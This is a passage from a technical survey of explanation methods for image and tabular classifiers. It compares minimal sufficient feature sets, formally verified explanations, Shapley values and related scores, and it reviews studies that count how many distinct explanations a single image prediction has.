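DD-CAM, the method behind the chest X-ray maps in the previous section, is adapted from a software engineering technique called delta debugging. Delta debugging takes an input that crashes a program and removes pieces of it as long as the program still crashes. Khadka and colleagues instead remove a network's internal units as long as its predicted class stays the same. They remove a unit by setting it to zero. In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where a learned pattern occurs in the image. In a vision transformer, they are the vectors that represent patches of the image.

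The search tries to discard large groups before small ones. Suppose a network has eight units and needs only units 2 and 4:

1. Switching off units 1–4 changes the prediction, but switching off 5–8 doesn't, so 5–8 go.
2. Of the remaining four, neither half can go. The search moves to single units and discards unit 1.
3. Units 2, 3 and 4 remain. Again no larger group can go, but unit 3 can.
4. Switching off either of the last two units changes the prediction, so the search returns $\{2, 4\}$.

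This takes 11 tests, whereas BackSelect would use 36 model calls. For $M$ units, the number of tests grows like $M \log M$ in favorable cases and $M^2$ in the worst. Each test takes little compute because it runs only the last part of the network.

Some networks add up the units' contributions at the end. For these, DD-CAM tests each unit only once, in sequence. Khadka and colleagues state that this shortcut gives the same guarantee as the full search: no single unit can be dropped from the result without changing the prediction. This is true if no unit counts against the predicted class, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose three units add 2, 2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, so the lead is 1. Dropping either of the first two would make the lead −1, so the procedure keeps both. It then drops the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either of the remaining units could now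 be dropped, but the procedure has already tested them, so it would need a second pass to remove one.

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven related methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, which they sorted into three groups by architecture. They used six measures per group, and DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The average loss of confidence when the image is filtered through the saliency map, one of the six measures, was 0.139, 0.161 and 0.083 for DD-CAM in the three groups, against 0.151, 0.168 and 0.138 for the best other method in each. DD-CAM took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image, while Grad-CAM took a few hundredths of a second or less.

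DD-CAM did worse than another method in three comparisons, two of them on sparsity. On the vision transformers, XGrad-CAM produced maps with a total activation of 0.118, compared with 0.201 for DD-CAM, but its loss of confidence was 0.861. Its maps were sparser because they left out parts of the image that the network's prediction depended on. A minimal set of internal units also doesn't have to produce the sparsest heat map, since a single unit can be active over a large part of the image.

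### Proving that a set is sufficient

All the methods so far test a set with one masking value. Stricter methods, known as formal or verified explanations, require a set $S$ to be *robustly sufficient*, which means that the predicted class stays the same for every value the features outside $S$ can take within a stated region. The region usually allows each of these features to move by at most $\varepsilon$ from its actual value.

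Testing individual inputs can't establish this, because the region contains infinitely many of them. The methods instead rely on verifiers, programs that calculate bounds on a network's output. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give a small example with three input features. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network's scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If features 2 and 3 stay at 1 and feature 1 can take any value from 0 to 1, a hidden neuron that computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives 15–22 for class 1 and 46–55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the network predicts class 2 whatever the value of feature 1, and $\{2, 3\}$ is robustly sufficient.

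The basic search is a single loop:

1. Start with all features fixed.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the decision would survive if that feature were also free to vary.
3. If so, leave it free from now on. If not, keep it fixed.
4. After the last feature, return the fixed ones.

One pass is enough to find a fully minimal set, meaning that no feature or group of features can be dropped. Robust sufficiency is monotone, as described earlier, so a feature that had to stay fixed at one point never becomes unnecessary later. This guarantee is therefore stronger than Proposition 1, even though the loop looks simpler than BackSelect.

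The order of the features still determines which minimal set is returned. Suppose the features in the four-feature model can take any value from 0 to 1, and the decision is again a score of at least 0.7. Going through them in the order $a, b, c, d$ frees the first three and returns $\{d\}$. Starting with $d$ frees $d$ and $a$ and returns $\{b, c\}$. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

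The search also can't save time by testing features separately and freeing all those that pass. The spam message's classification stays the same if either "claim" or "bank" is removed, but changes if both are. FAME instead calculates the most that each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead and adds these amounts up. If the guaranteed lead is 10 and three pixels could reduce it by at most 6, 5 and 3, FAME can free the first and third together but not the first and second. The bounds can overestimate these reductions, so a set that is minimal according to them may still contain unneeded features, which a further round of exact checks can remove.

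### Verifiers that run out of time

Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so verifiers work with a time limit. If a check reaches that limit, the usual loop keeps the feature fixed, so the set remains provably sufficient but may not be minimal.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) illustrates this with a network that classifies breast cancer data from nine features. The standard loop returned features 6, 7 and 9. The verifier found a change that altered the diagnosis when it tested feature 6, but it timed out on 7 and 9, so those two may have been unnecessary. On a network with about 230,000 activation units, the same procedure marked so much of a handwritten digit that the result explained very little.

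FaVeX reports features with a proven effect separately from undecided ones. It also lets the undecided features vary during later tests, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the decision. In the nine-feature example, it found such changes for features 6, 8 and 9 and left only feature 7 undecided. The total set grew from three features to four, but the reader can now tell which ones have a proven effect.

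Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the time each query takes. Their method merges neurons that behave alike into a much smaller network, whose output is a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. A set of features that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the small network fails the test, the method runs the input that caused the failure on the original. If the original's decision changes too, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the merging may have caused the failure, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

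In a three-feature example, feature 3 alone is sufficient for the prediction, but this can't be proved using the network with all three hidden neurons merged. That network's output ranges for the two classes are 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap. When one neuron is separated from the others, the ranges shrink to 8–22 and 37–55. They no longer overlap, so the proof succeeds.

The method eventually returns the same set as the ordinary loop, and it took 36% to 56% less time on three image datasets. With a limit of 100 seconds per image on handwritten digits, it returned an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, while the ordinary loop returned 409. It still needed almost three hours per image on a dataset of traffic signs.

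A quarter of the image is a large explanation, partly because of the time limit and partly because requiring a proof over every value in the region tends to enlarge the set. Izza and colleagues relax this requirement so that the decision must hold for only a large share of the possible values. On networks with binary weights, this made the sets one to two thirds shorter. However, sufficiency is then no longer monotone.

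### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to do the selecting. Their method, sufficient subset training, adds a second output to the classifier: a score between 0 and 1 for each input feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice, once in full and once with all other features masked. The quantity to minimize is:

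$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes predictions that change when the input is masked. The third is the sum of the feature scores, so it favors small sets. Raising $\xi$ makes the sets smaller, but fewer of them are sufficient.

The masked features can take fixed values, random values, or values chosen by an attack that tries to change the prediction. The researchers trained image networks with the attack, then tested on new images how often a set kept the prediction when an attacker could change every other pixel by up to 0.12. For comparison, they ran SIS and Fong and Vedaldi's optimized masks on ordinary networks:

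| Method | Handwritten digits: size / survived | CIFAR-10: size / survived | ImageNet: size / survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.15% / 77.3% |
| Optimized masks | 40.4% / 97.6% | 60.7% / 92.4% | 79.0% / 90.9% |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.46% / 80.9% |

The trained networks produce their explanations almost instantly, while SIS took over four minutes per ImageNet photograph. But nothing guarantees that an individual set is sufficient, and on ImageNet about one in five was not. The networks' accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on the digits and fell by 4.7 on ImageNet. As with adversarial training, the explanation describes the retrained network, not a model already in use.

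Surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because a better attack might have succeeded. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked SIS sets for robust sufficiency and found that only 22% had it on handwritten digits and none did on CIFAR-10. They used different networks, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. SIS was not designed to guarantee robust sufficiency, and a later section discusses whether masking with average values is a fair test.

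### What each method guarantees

| Method | When is the set sufficient? | What can't be dropped from it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | With one chosen masking value | Any single feature | About $d^2/2$ model calls per set |
| Batched Gradient SIS | With one chosen masking value | No guarantee | One gradient per block of features |
| Optimized masks | Only if checked afterwards | No guarantee | One gradient per optimization step |
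| DD-CAM, full search | With the other internal units at zero | Any single unit | Up to about $M^2$ partial model runs |
| Verification loop, with or without merged neurons | For every value in the region | Any feature or group, if no query times out | One or more verifier queries per feature |
| Sufficient subset training | No guarantee for a single input | No guarantee | Retraining, then one model run |

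SIS is the best-supported compromise for a reader who wants a short explanation, because its sets are small and anyone can check them with a few model runs. Someone certifying a safety-critical system has more reason to accept the larger sets and long running times of verification. Neither method gives the developer from the interviews a list of every relevant feature.

No method in the table guarantees the smallest set. Bassan, Eliav and Gur showed that, for a fixed masking value, finding a small enough set is among the hardest problems in the class NP, so it may be hard even though checking a proposed set takes a single model call.

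For robust sufficiency, even checking whether a given set is sufficient is hard. Finding a smallest set means deciding whether *there is* a set of at most $k$ features that keeps the decision the same *for all* permitted values of the others. Problems that combine "there is" and "for all" in this way make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$, and the researchers proved that finding a smallest robust set is complete for this class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in it. Computer scientists generally believe such problems are harder than those in NP. With a perfect, instant verifier, the loop above would easily find a minimal set, but finding the smallest one would still be an NP problem.

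Even finding a set close to the smallest is hard in the worst case. For a fixed masking value and $n$ features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon > 0$. Returning the entire input already achieves a factor of $n$, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result that is much better unless P equals NP. For robust sets, the corresponding factor is $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$. These worst-case results don't rule out greedy search finding very small sets on ordinary networks, but they do mean that users can't assume the set they are shown is close to the smallest.

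An exact search remains possible when the features are few. To explain a classifier of 3D scans, *MiSS* (2026) first groups the points of a scan into larger parts. It tests each part alone, then uses a logic solver to propose combinations and checks each one on the classifier. If the search finishes within its budget, the result is the smallest sufficient combination, apart from sampling error in the checks; otherwise, it is the smallest one found so far. Grouping makes the search feasible but the result coarser, since a part counts as needed even if the classifier uses only a few of its points.

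## The case for showing every feature the model uses

People who want fuller maps worry about features like the snow around the husky. A minimal set can leave out the snow even if the network also uses it, and relying on snow could cause errors on other photographs. Boggust and colleagues expect models to have several sets of features that are each enough for a confident, correct prediction. One developer they interviewed was interested in methods that return a different map on each run, since repeated runs might reveal more reasons for the same decision.

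When an input is redundant in this way, a minimal set needs only one piece of the evidence. If another piece is a shortcut, the model can rely on it without the map marking it.

### A boat with a watermark

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a boat with a watermark in one corner, and the only two features are the hull $h$ and the watermark $w$. The model's confidence in "boat" is 0 with both masked, 0.95 with only the hull visible, 0.92 with only the watermark visible, and 0.99 with both visible. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.9.

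The SIS algorithm masks the watermark first, because that lowers the model's confidence less, and returns $\{h\}$, which is a correct minimal sufficient set. But a reviewer who sees only this set won't learn that the watermark alone could have led to the same prediction, or that the model might also classify a watermarked photograph of an empty lake as a boat.

The table compares four kinds of explanation. It also shows what happens if the watermark alone gives a confidence of only 0.85, or if the threshold rises to 0.97.

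| Explanation | Original case | Watermark alone gives 0.85 | Threshold of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minimal set | {h} | {h} | {h, w} |
| SIS-collection | {h}, {w} | {h} | {h, w} |
| Shapley values of h and w | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.545, 0.445 | 0.51, 0.48 |
| Confidence lost by masking only h, or only w | 0.07, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.04 |

In the original case, the SIS-collection solves the problem because it also finds the watermark. It no longer does so when the watermark alone gives a confidence of 0.85, which is below the threshold but would still worry most reviewers. The watermark's Shapley value is nearly the same in both cases.

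Raising the threshold to 0.97 has the opposite effect, because neither feature reaches it alone and the only minimal set contains both. At 0.93, the hull is enough but the watermark isn't, so $\{h\}$ is the only minimal set. The watermark is therefore relevant at 0.9, irrelevant at 0.93 and necessary at 0.97, for the same model and photograph. Anyone who uses minimal sets to look for shortcuts should try several thresholds.

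Masking one feature at a time gives the most misleading picture. Each feature covers for the other, so neither seems to matter much.

A supporter of minimal sets can fairly answer that $\{h\}$ explains why this photograph got its label, and that the empty lake is a different photograph. The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. The hull is enough to justify one decision, but someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know what other features it uses.

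### How Shapley values and the sum rule share out credit

Shapley values try to credit every feature that contributes anything. For an input with a set $F$ of $d$ features, the value of feature $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. In the boat example, the two features can be added in two orders. The watermark adds 0.92 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes after the hull, which averages 0.48. In either order, the two steps together raise the confidence from 0 to 0.99, so the Shapley values also add up to 0.99, as the sum rule requires.

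The sum rule makes it harder to leave evidence out. The losses from masking each of the two features separately total only 0.11, leaving 0.88 of the model's confidence unexplained. But the rule doesn't determine how credit is divided, and a map that gives the hull 0.99 and the watermark 0 would also satisfy it. Shapley values give the watermark a share because they average over the orders in which features are added.

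Integrated gradients gets a similar result by averaging gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the hull and watermark fade in together, and the confidence at intermediate strengths is $0.95h + 0.92w - 0.88hw$. The derivatives fall from 0.95 and 0.92 at the start of the path to 0.07 and 0.04 at the end, the same figures as for masking one feature at a time. Their averages along the path are 0.51 and 0.48. A plain gradient map would show only the values at the end, where each feature is nearly redundant given the other.

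Models that combine features differently can also have the same Shapley values. A model that adds 0.51 for the hull and 0.48 for the watermark would have the same scores as the original model, but the watermark alone would give it a confidence of only 0.48. A reviewer who couldn't distinguish the two models by their scores could do so by their minimal sets, which at a threshold of 0.9 are $\{h\}$ and $\{w\}$ for the original model and $\{h, w\}$ for the additive one.

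Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, make this point with small text models whose rules they know exactly. One rates a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with all three words, the minimal set that keeps the score at 0.9 is {very, good}. The Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so "nice" ranks above "very" even though the rating depends on "very". Both explanations are accurate, because "nice" contributes nothing to the 0.9 but would keep the rating at 0.7 if "good" were missing.

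Minimal sets can also hide features that cancel out. Another of their models adds up the ratings for different aspects of a beer. For a beer with an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), it returns 1. The minimal set is {amazing, appearance} because smell and taste cancel, although the model used both. The Shapley values mark "good" (0.40) and "bad" (−0.23), but they give "taste" only 0.03 and "smell" 0.15, as though smell mattered much more than taste. Camburu and colleagues suggest that using both kinds of explanation might help people understand the model better, and the boat example supports this. The Shapley values point to the watermark, and a minimal set can then show whether the watermark is enough by itself.

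### Deciding whether a feature is relevant

A developer who wants every cue that could support a decision needs all the relevant features, which are those that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Necessary features are much easier to find but wouldn't help here. The boat has none at a threshold of 0.9, because the hull and the watermark can replace each other.

As in the spam message, one can tell whether a feature is necessary by checking once whether the other features are sufficient without it. This check is fast for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers under the strict definition of sufficiency that Huang and colleagues use.

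Deciding whether a feature is relevant is also quick for decision trees, but it is NP-hard for several other kinds of model. For random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, Huang and colleagues show only that the problem is in $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of problems of the form "is there an $x$ such that a given condition, quick to check, holds for every $y$?"

A positive answer is at least easy to confirm. If a set of features is sufficient but removing feature $t$ makes it insufficient, every minimal sufficient set inside it contains $t$, so $t$ is relevant. Huang and colleagues use a logic solver to look for such a set. Each time a candidate fails, the solver rules out others that would fail for the same reason.

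For example, a classifier might output 1 when at least two of its first three features are 1 and ignore the fourth. For an input of all ones, the search for feature 1 tests {1}, which is not sufficient, then {1, 2}, which is sufficient but would not be without feature 1, so feature 1 is relevant. The search for feature 4 tests five candidates before the solver finds that no more remain. Features 1, 2 and 3 are all relevant, but none is necessary.

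This kind of query suits an auditor who suspects something specific, such as that a protected characteristic can support a loan decision. On logic circuits with 183 to 513 features, a query took less than 25 seconds on average, though the slowest took more than 15 minutes. Listing every relevant feature would require one query per feature.

Relevance also covers explanations of what would change the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from a known duality, again for the strict definition. The features that appear in minimal sufficient sets are exactly those that appear in minimal sets of features that can be changed to flip the decision, so an irrelevant feature appears in neither.

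### Scores that count minimal sets

A list of relevant features does not rank them. Izza and colleagues describe formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. In the spam message, "prize" belongs to both minimal sets and scores 1, while "claim", "bank" and "details" each belong to one and score 1/2. A score above 0 means the feature is relevant, and a score of 1 means it is necessary.

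Computing the exact score requires all the minimal sets, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Counting them can also give strange results when features depend on one another. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier that copies its last feature. In every possible input, that feature is 1 exactly when about half or more of the others are 1.

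With 11 features, "about half" means at least 5 of the first 10. If every feature is 1, any 5 of the first 10 are sufficient for the output of 1, because they guarantee the value of the last feature. This gives 252 minimal sufficient sets, plus one that contains only the last feature. Each of the first 10 features belongs to 126 of these 253 sets, so it scores almost 1/2. The last feature scores 1/253, even though it is the only one the classifier uses.

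Cooper and Amgoud address this by dropping any explanation that another one subsumes, meaning that the other applies to all the same cases and more. In this example, that leaves only the last feature. The filtering makes explanations harder to compute, and users have to know which combinations of features are impossible. The example also shows that the phrase "every feature the model uses" can mislead, because a feature the classifier never reads can still be relevant if relevance takes into account the known dependencies between features.

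### Dense scores can mislead too

Marking more features doesn't guarantee that the important ones stand out. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that, for any number of features above a minimum of two or three, there are classifiers with yes/no inputs whose Shapley values misrepresent relevance. In one four-feature example, an input has the minimal sufficient sets {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Feature 3 is in neither set, so it is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.083, while the relevant feature 4 gets 0.

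Their version of the Shapley value fills in the missing features in every possible way and averages the outputs, instead of using a masking value. Knowing feature 4 then makes an output of 1 more likely in some combinations and less likely in others, and these effects cancel out. In a more extreme example, a decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), such scores are likely to mislead people who use them to decide which features to examine.

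These proofs show that the problem exists for models of any size, but they don't show how often it occurs in trained models. They also assume that a score should measure a feature's relevance to the one decision being explained. Feature 3 does affect the classifier's output on other inputs, so a developer interested in the whole model might not mind seeing it marked, though a score of 0 for feature 4 is harder to defend.

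*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a broader result about methods that obey both the sum rule and a second rule, linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Under linearity, if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Consider two models that look only at the strength of a watermark, from 0 (masked) to 1 (as it appears in the photograph):

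- The first model's confidence rises from 0 to 0.9 as the watermark reaches half strength, then stays flat. The sum rule gives the watermark a score of 0.9, although fading it slightly would change nothing.
- The second model's confidence starts at 0.9, drops to 0 at half strength and climbs back to 0.9 at full strength. The watermark's score is 0, although fading it slightly would lower the confidence.

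In both cases, the score measures the difference between the two ends, but the user wants to know what happens near one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any score and any behavior near the input, a moderately flexible class of models contains a model with both. A test based only on the scores therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a clinical trials study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result. The second watermark model shows why values close to zero don't support that conclusion.

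The theorem is about the worst case, so they also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight standard datasets. One task was to predict from the scores whether a small change to a feature would move the output unusually far. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing. But the image tests changed single pixels, so they are weaker evidence of whether a map would reveal an entire watermark.

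Camburu and colleagues found that dense scores can also go wrong when masking creates evidence that wasn't there. One of their models rates only the smell of a beer and assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the rating comes from "peculiar". But "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar", because masking "Tastes" makes the model apply "horrible" to the smell.

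Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. For a suspected watermark of 10 pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms. This assumes that the limit on how fast the model's output can change is known and that someone already suspects the watermark. A developer looking for unknown shortcuts still needs clues about where to look, and a dense map can provide them even if its scores prove nothing.

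### Credit for distracting features

A dense map can also give a positive score to a feature that counts against the label in that image. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) defines a *contextual distractor* as a feature that lowers the class score when added to the rest of the image. The same feature may still raise the class score when little else is visible. Shapley values average over both situations, so a distractor's Shapley value can be positive.

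They compare Shapley values with the least core, another way of dividing up credit in game theory. It asks what each group of features could achieve alone and chooses scores $a_i$ so that no group gets much less than that:

$$\min_{a,\;\varepsilon \ge 0} \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in F} a_i = f(x), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} a_i \ge f(x_S) - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } S \subseteq F$$

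Suppose a model gives each half of a cat a "cat" score of 0.3 alone and the two halves together a score of 1. A red marker adds 0.2 when at most half of the cat is visible but lowers the score of the whole cat to 0.8. The marker's Shapley value is 0.07. The least core gives it 0, because any credit for the marker would leave the two halves' combined credit further below the 1 they score without it.

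Nagarajan and colleagues ran a version of this test on photographs. They put a red marker on every dog photograph and 30% of the cat photographs in a training set, and none on the birds. In most of 100 cat images, Shapley values assigned the marker more credit than the least core did. In an ordinary photograph of a stove, Shapley values assigned the fire 3.60 and the least core assigned it 0.85, although adding the fire when the rest of the photograph was visible lowered the network's "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. For a flag on a flagpole, Shapley values assigned 3.76 and the least core 1.77.

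Whether less credit is better depends on the task. The fire isn't needed to recognize this stove, but it could lead the network to see a stove in a photograph where little else is visible. A developer looking for shortcuts needs to know that. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two scores may itself point to a shortcut. The least core can still credit redundant evidence. For the boat, it gives 0.51 and 0.48, the same as the Shapley values, and the two methods agree for any two features whose evidence overlaps. The least core takes a lot of computation because every possible group of features adds a condition, and in practice the researchers used only a sample of the groups.

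### No natural cut-off

A map that shows every feature the model uses still needs a rule for what to leave out. Relevance could serve as that rule, but it may exclude few features. Huang and colleagues tested randomly chosen features and found that 85–100% were relevant in the logic circuits and 35–74% in small networks trained on five tabular datasets. Izza and colleagues note that the set of all features with a score above 0 is much larger than a single minimal set, so they look for shorter approximations.

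Ranking the features and letting the reader decide where to stop works only if the ranking is dependable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once accurately reflect each trained model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order. If nearly every boat in the training data had a watermark, one training run might produce a model that relies more on the hull and the next a model that relies more on the watermark. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. Their result is about importance across a whole dataset. It matters less to someone examining one finished model, because a change after retraining may be real information about the new model.

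Applying a cut-off to the scores can again hide features the model uses. If the boat's watermark covers 400 pixels, its Shapley value of 0.48 comes to 0.0012 per pixel. A cut-off of 0.005 would remove the entire watermark but keep a single bright pixel on the hull that scores 0.01. Adding up the scores within each region before applying the cut-off would keep the watermark, provided one region matches it.

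## How many minimal sets one image prediction has

A minimal set hides other sufficient evidence only if the prediction has more than one minimal set. Researchers have searched thousands of photographs for second sets. The share of images that have one ranges from about 5% to 98%, depending on the network and the rules for counting, especially how confident the network has to stay and how much two sets may overlap.

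### A search over 49 patches

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided photographs from the ImageNet validation set into 7 by 7 grids and looked for small groups of patches that keep VGG, an older image classifier, confident in its label. A group was sufficient if, with all other patches set to zero, the network kept at least 90% of its full-image confidence in the original label. The required confidence is therefore 0.81 for a photograph that the network labels with a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.45 for one it labels with 0.5.

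A grid of 49 patches has about 560 trillion subsets. The researchers used beam search, which builds up several groups at once and keeps only the most promising:

1. Start $w$ groups, each with one of the $w$ highest-scoring patches in a heat map of the image.
2. Extend every group in 15 ways, using the 15 highest-scoring patches it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the network on all the extended groups and keep the $w$ that give the highest confidence.
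4. Repeat until the groups reach the threshold.

Unlike BackSelect, this search starts from a masked image, so it can overlook patches that matter only in combination. Following several groups of patches at once reduces that risk. For comparison, the researchers also tried combinations drawn from only the 10 highest-scoring patches.

The search found a sufficient set of 10 patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture, for about 80% of the images. The other 20% needed between 11 and 49 patches, so for some photographs even the smallest set found covers most of the picture. When Grad-CAM or I-GOS (a method that optimizes a mask) chose the patches, 10 or fewer were sufficient for only about 50% of the images.

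### Two tables that disagree

To count the sets in an image, Shitole and colleagues first required that no two sets share a patch, then allowed them to share one. They published the average number of sets in one table and the percentage of images with each number in another. The main figures from both are:

| Search | Average, no shared patch | Images with one set | Average, one shared patch allowed | Images with one set |
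|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of 10 patches | 1.56 | 87% | 3.16 | 79% |
| Beam search, $w = 3$ | 1.72 | 84% | 4.18 | 65% |
| Beam search, $w = 15$ | 1.87 | 79% | 4.51 | 59% |

The averages and percentages can't describe the same counts. In the widest search without shared patches, 79% of images had one set, 15% had two, 2% had three and 1% had four, which gives an average of about 1.2. The table of averages gives 1.87, which would require the other 21% of images to average more than five sets each. The table also gives two as the most common number of sets for this search, while the percentages give one. For $w = 3$, the search as the paper describes it returns at most three sets, yet its average with one shared patch is 4.18.

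Later evidence supports the percentages. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, ran the same team's software on VGG19 and about 3,900 ImageNet photographs, again without overlap. It found one set in 83% of them, and their counts work out to an average of 1.25. Li (2021), in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a review of the team's own work, puts the share of images with more than one set at about 30% when one shared patch is allowed. The percentage table has 31% of images with two to five sets under that rule. (Li also gives the number of photographs as 5,000, where the original paper has 50,000.)

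Under these rules, the search finds a second, separate set in roughly one image in six, so the paper's figure of "an average of 2 explanations per image" without overlap is probably too high.

### Structured attention graphs

Several overlapping sets are hard to take in as a list, so Shitole and colleagues draw them as a *structured attention graph*. The graph has up to three minimal sets at the top, chosen to share as few patches as possible. Each one branches into copies with one patch removed, then two, and so on, each labeled with the network's confidence. A branch ends once the confidence drops below 40%.

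In one example, VGG mistakes a photograph of a seashore for a shopping cart because a fence looks like one. The confidence in "shopping cart" is 52% with only the fence visible and over 83% with the fence and its reflection, while the reflection alone isn't enough. A minimal set would contain both but wouldn't show that the fence accounts for most of the confidence.

The researchers tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups of 20. Each student saw ten photographs and, for each one, chose which of two partly covered versions the network would more confidently give its original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. Students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS maps and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM maps. Guessing would average 5. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were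 right than when they were wrong, which wasn't true of the students with single maps.

Li reports that participants spent 70% more time with the graphs than with heat maps, and that an earlier design of the graphs hadn't improved their answers. With that design, people spent much of their time matching patches in the question to patches in the graph. After the team added highlighting to show the matches, accuracy rose from 66% to 86% and response times fell by 30%.

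Another 40 students used one of two reduced versions, either the graph without the highlighting or only the minimal sets at the top, with the highlighting. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full version. So showing several minimal sets was only part of what helped, and people also used the information about how the confidence changes as patches disappear. Shitole and colleagues report that students with the unhighlighted graph still scored higher than those with either kind of single map, but they don't report this comparison for the minimal sets alone. The study therefore doesn't establish that three minimal sets are better than one heat map.

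The task also suited the graphs, because the questions were about partly covered images and a graph is a collection of partly covered images with the answers attached. According to Li, the study used images with multiple explanations, which are a minority by the team's count. The graphs' advantage over a single map could be smaller for a photograph with one minimal set.

### Counting by label instead of confidence

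Chockler and colleagues object that a set can pass the 90% rule even if the network would give the masked image a different label. If a network classifies a photograph as "wolf" with a confidence of 0.30, a set passes even when the masked image gets 0.28 for "wolf" and 0.40 for "husky". This was uncommon at the 90% threshold. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the original label came first for 94% of the sets the older software found, compared with 2% when the threshold was close to zero.

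Their own tool, MULTEX, uses a definition from the theory of actual causality, which specifies when one event counts as a cause of another. For images, a cause under this definition is a minimal sufficient set, but with a different test for sufficiency. The model must rank the original label first, but its confidence in that label can be low.

MULTEX first ranks pixels by *responsibility*. A feature's responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest cause that contains it. In the spam message, masking "prize" alone changes the verdict, so its responsibility is 1. Masking "claim" changes the verdict only if "bank" or "details" is also masked, so these three words each score 1/2. "Your" and "send" score 0. Exact responsibilities take too much computation for images, so MULTEX estimates them by masking random regions, dividing the important ones further, and combining the results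 of several runs.

It then searches for separate sets:

1. Show the network only the pixels inside a circle at a random position.
2. If the original label doesn't come back, enlarge the circle. If that fails, move it towards pixels with higher responsibility.
3. Once the label comes back, rebuild the set from the pixels inside the circle, adding those with the highest responsibility first and stopping when the label returns.
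4. From all the sets found, keep as many as possible without exceeding the permitted overlap.

A single set can omit a cue that supports the label, as in a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the sets that MULTEX finds include part of the racket and give that label a confidence of about 0.23. A third contains only part of the player's shorts and gives 0.25.

Chockler and colleagues published how many non-overlapping sets each tool found per image. From their counts for ImageNet, the share of images with at least two sets is:

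| Network | Older software, 90% rule | MULTEX, 90% rule | MULTEX, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 5% | 31% |

The paper claims that MULTEX consistently finds more sets than the older software. At the 90% threshold, this holds for ResNet50 but not for the other two networks. Both tools use approximate searches, so a second set may exist even when they find only one.

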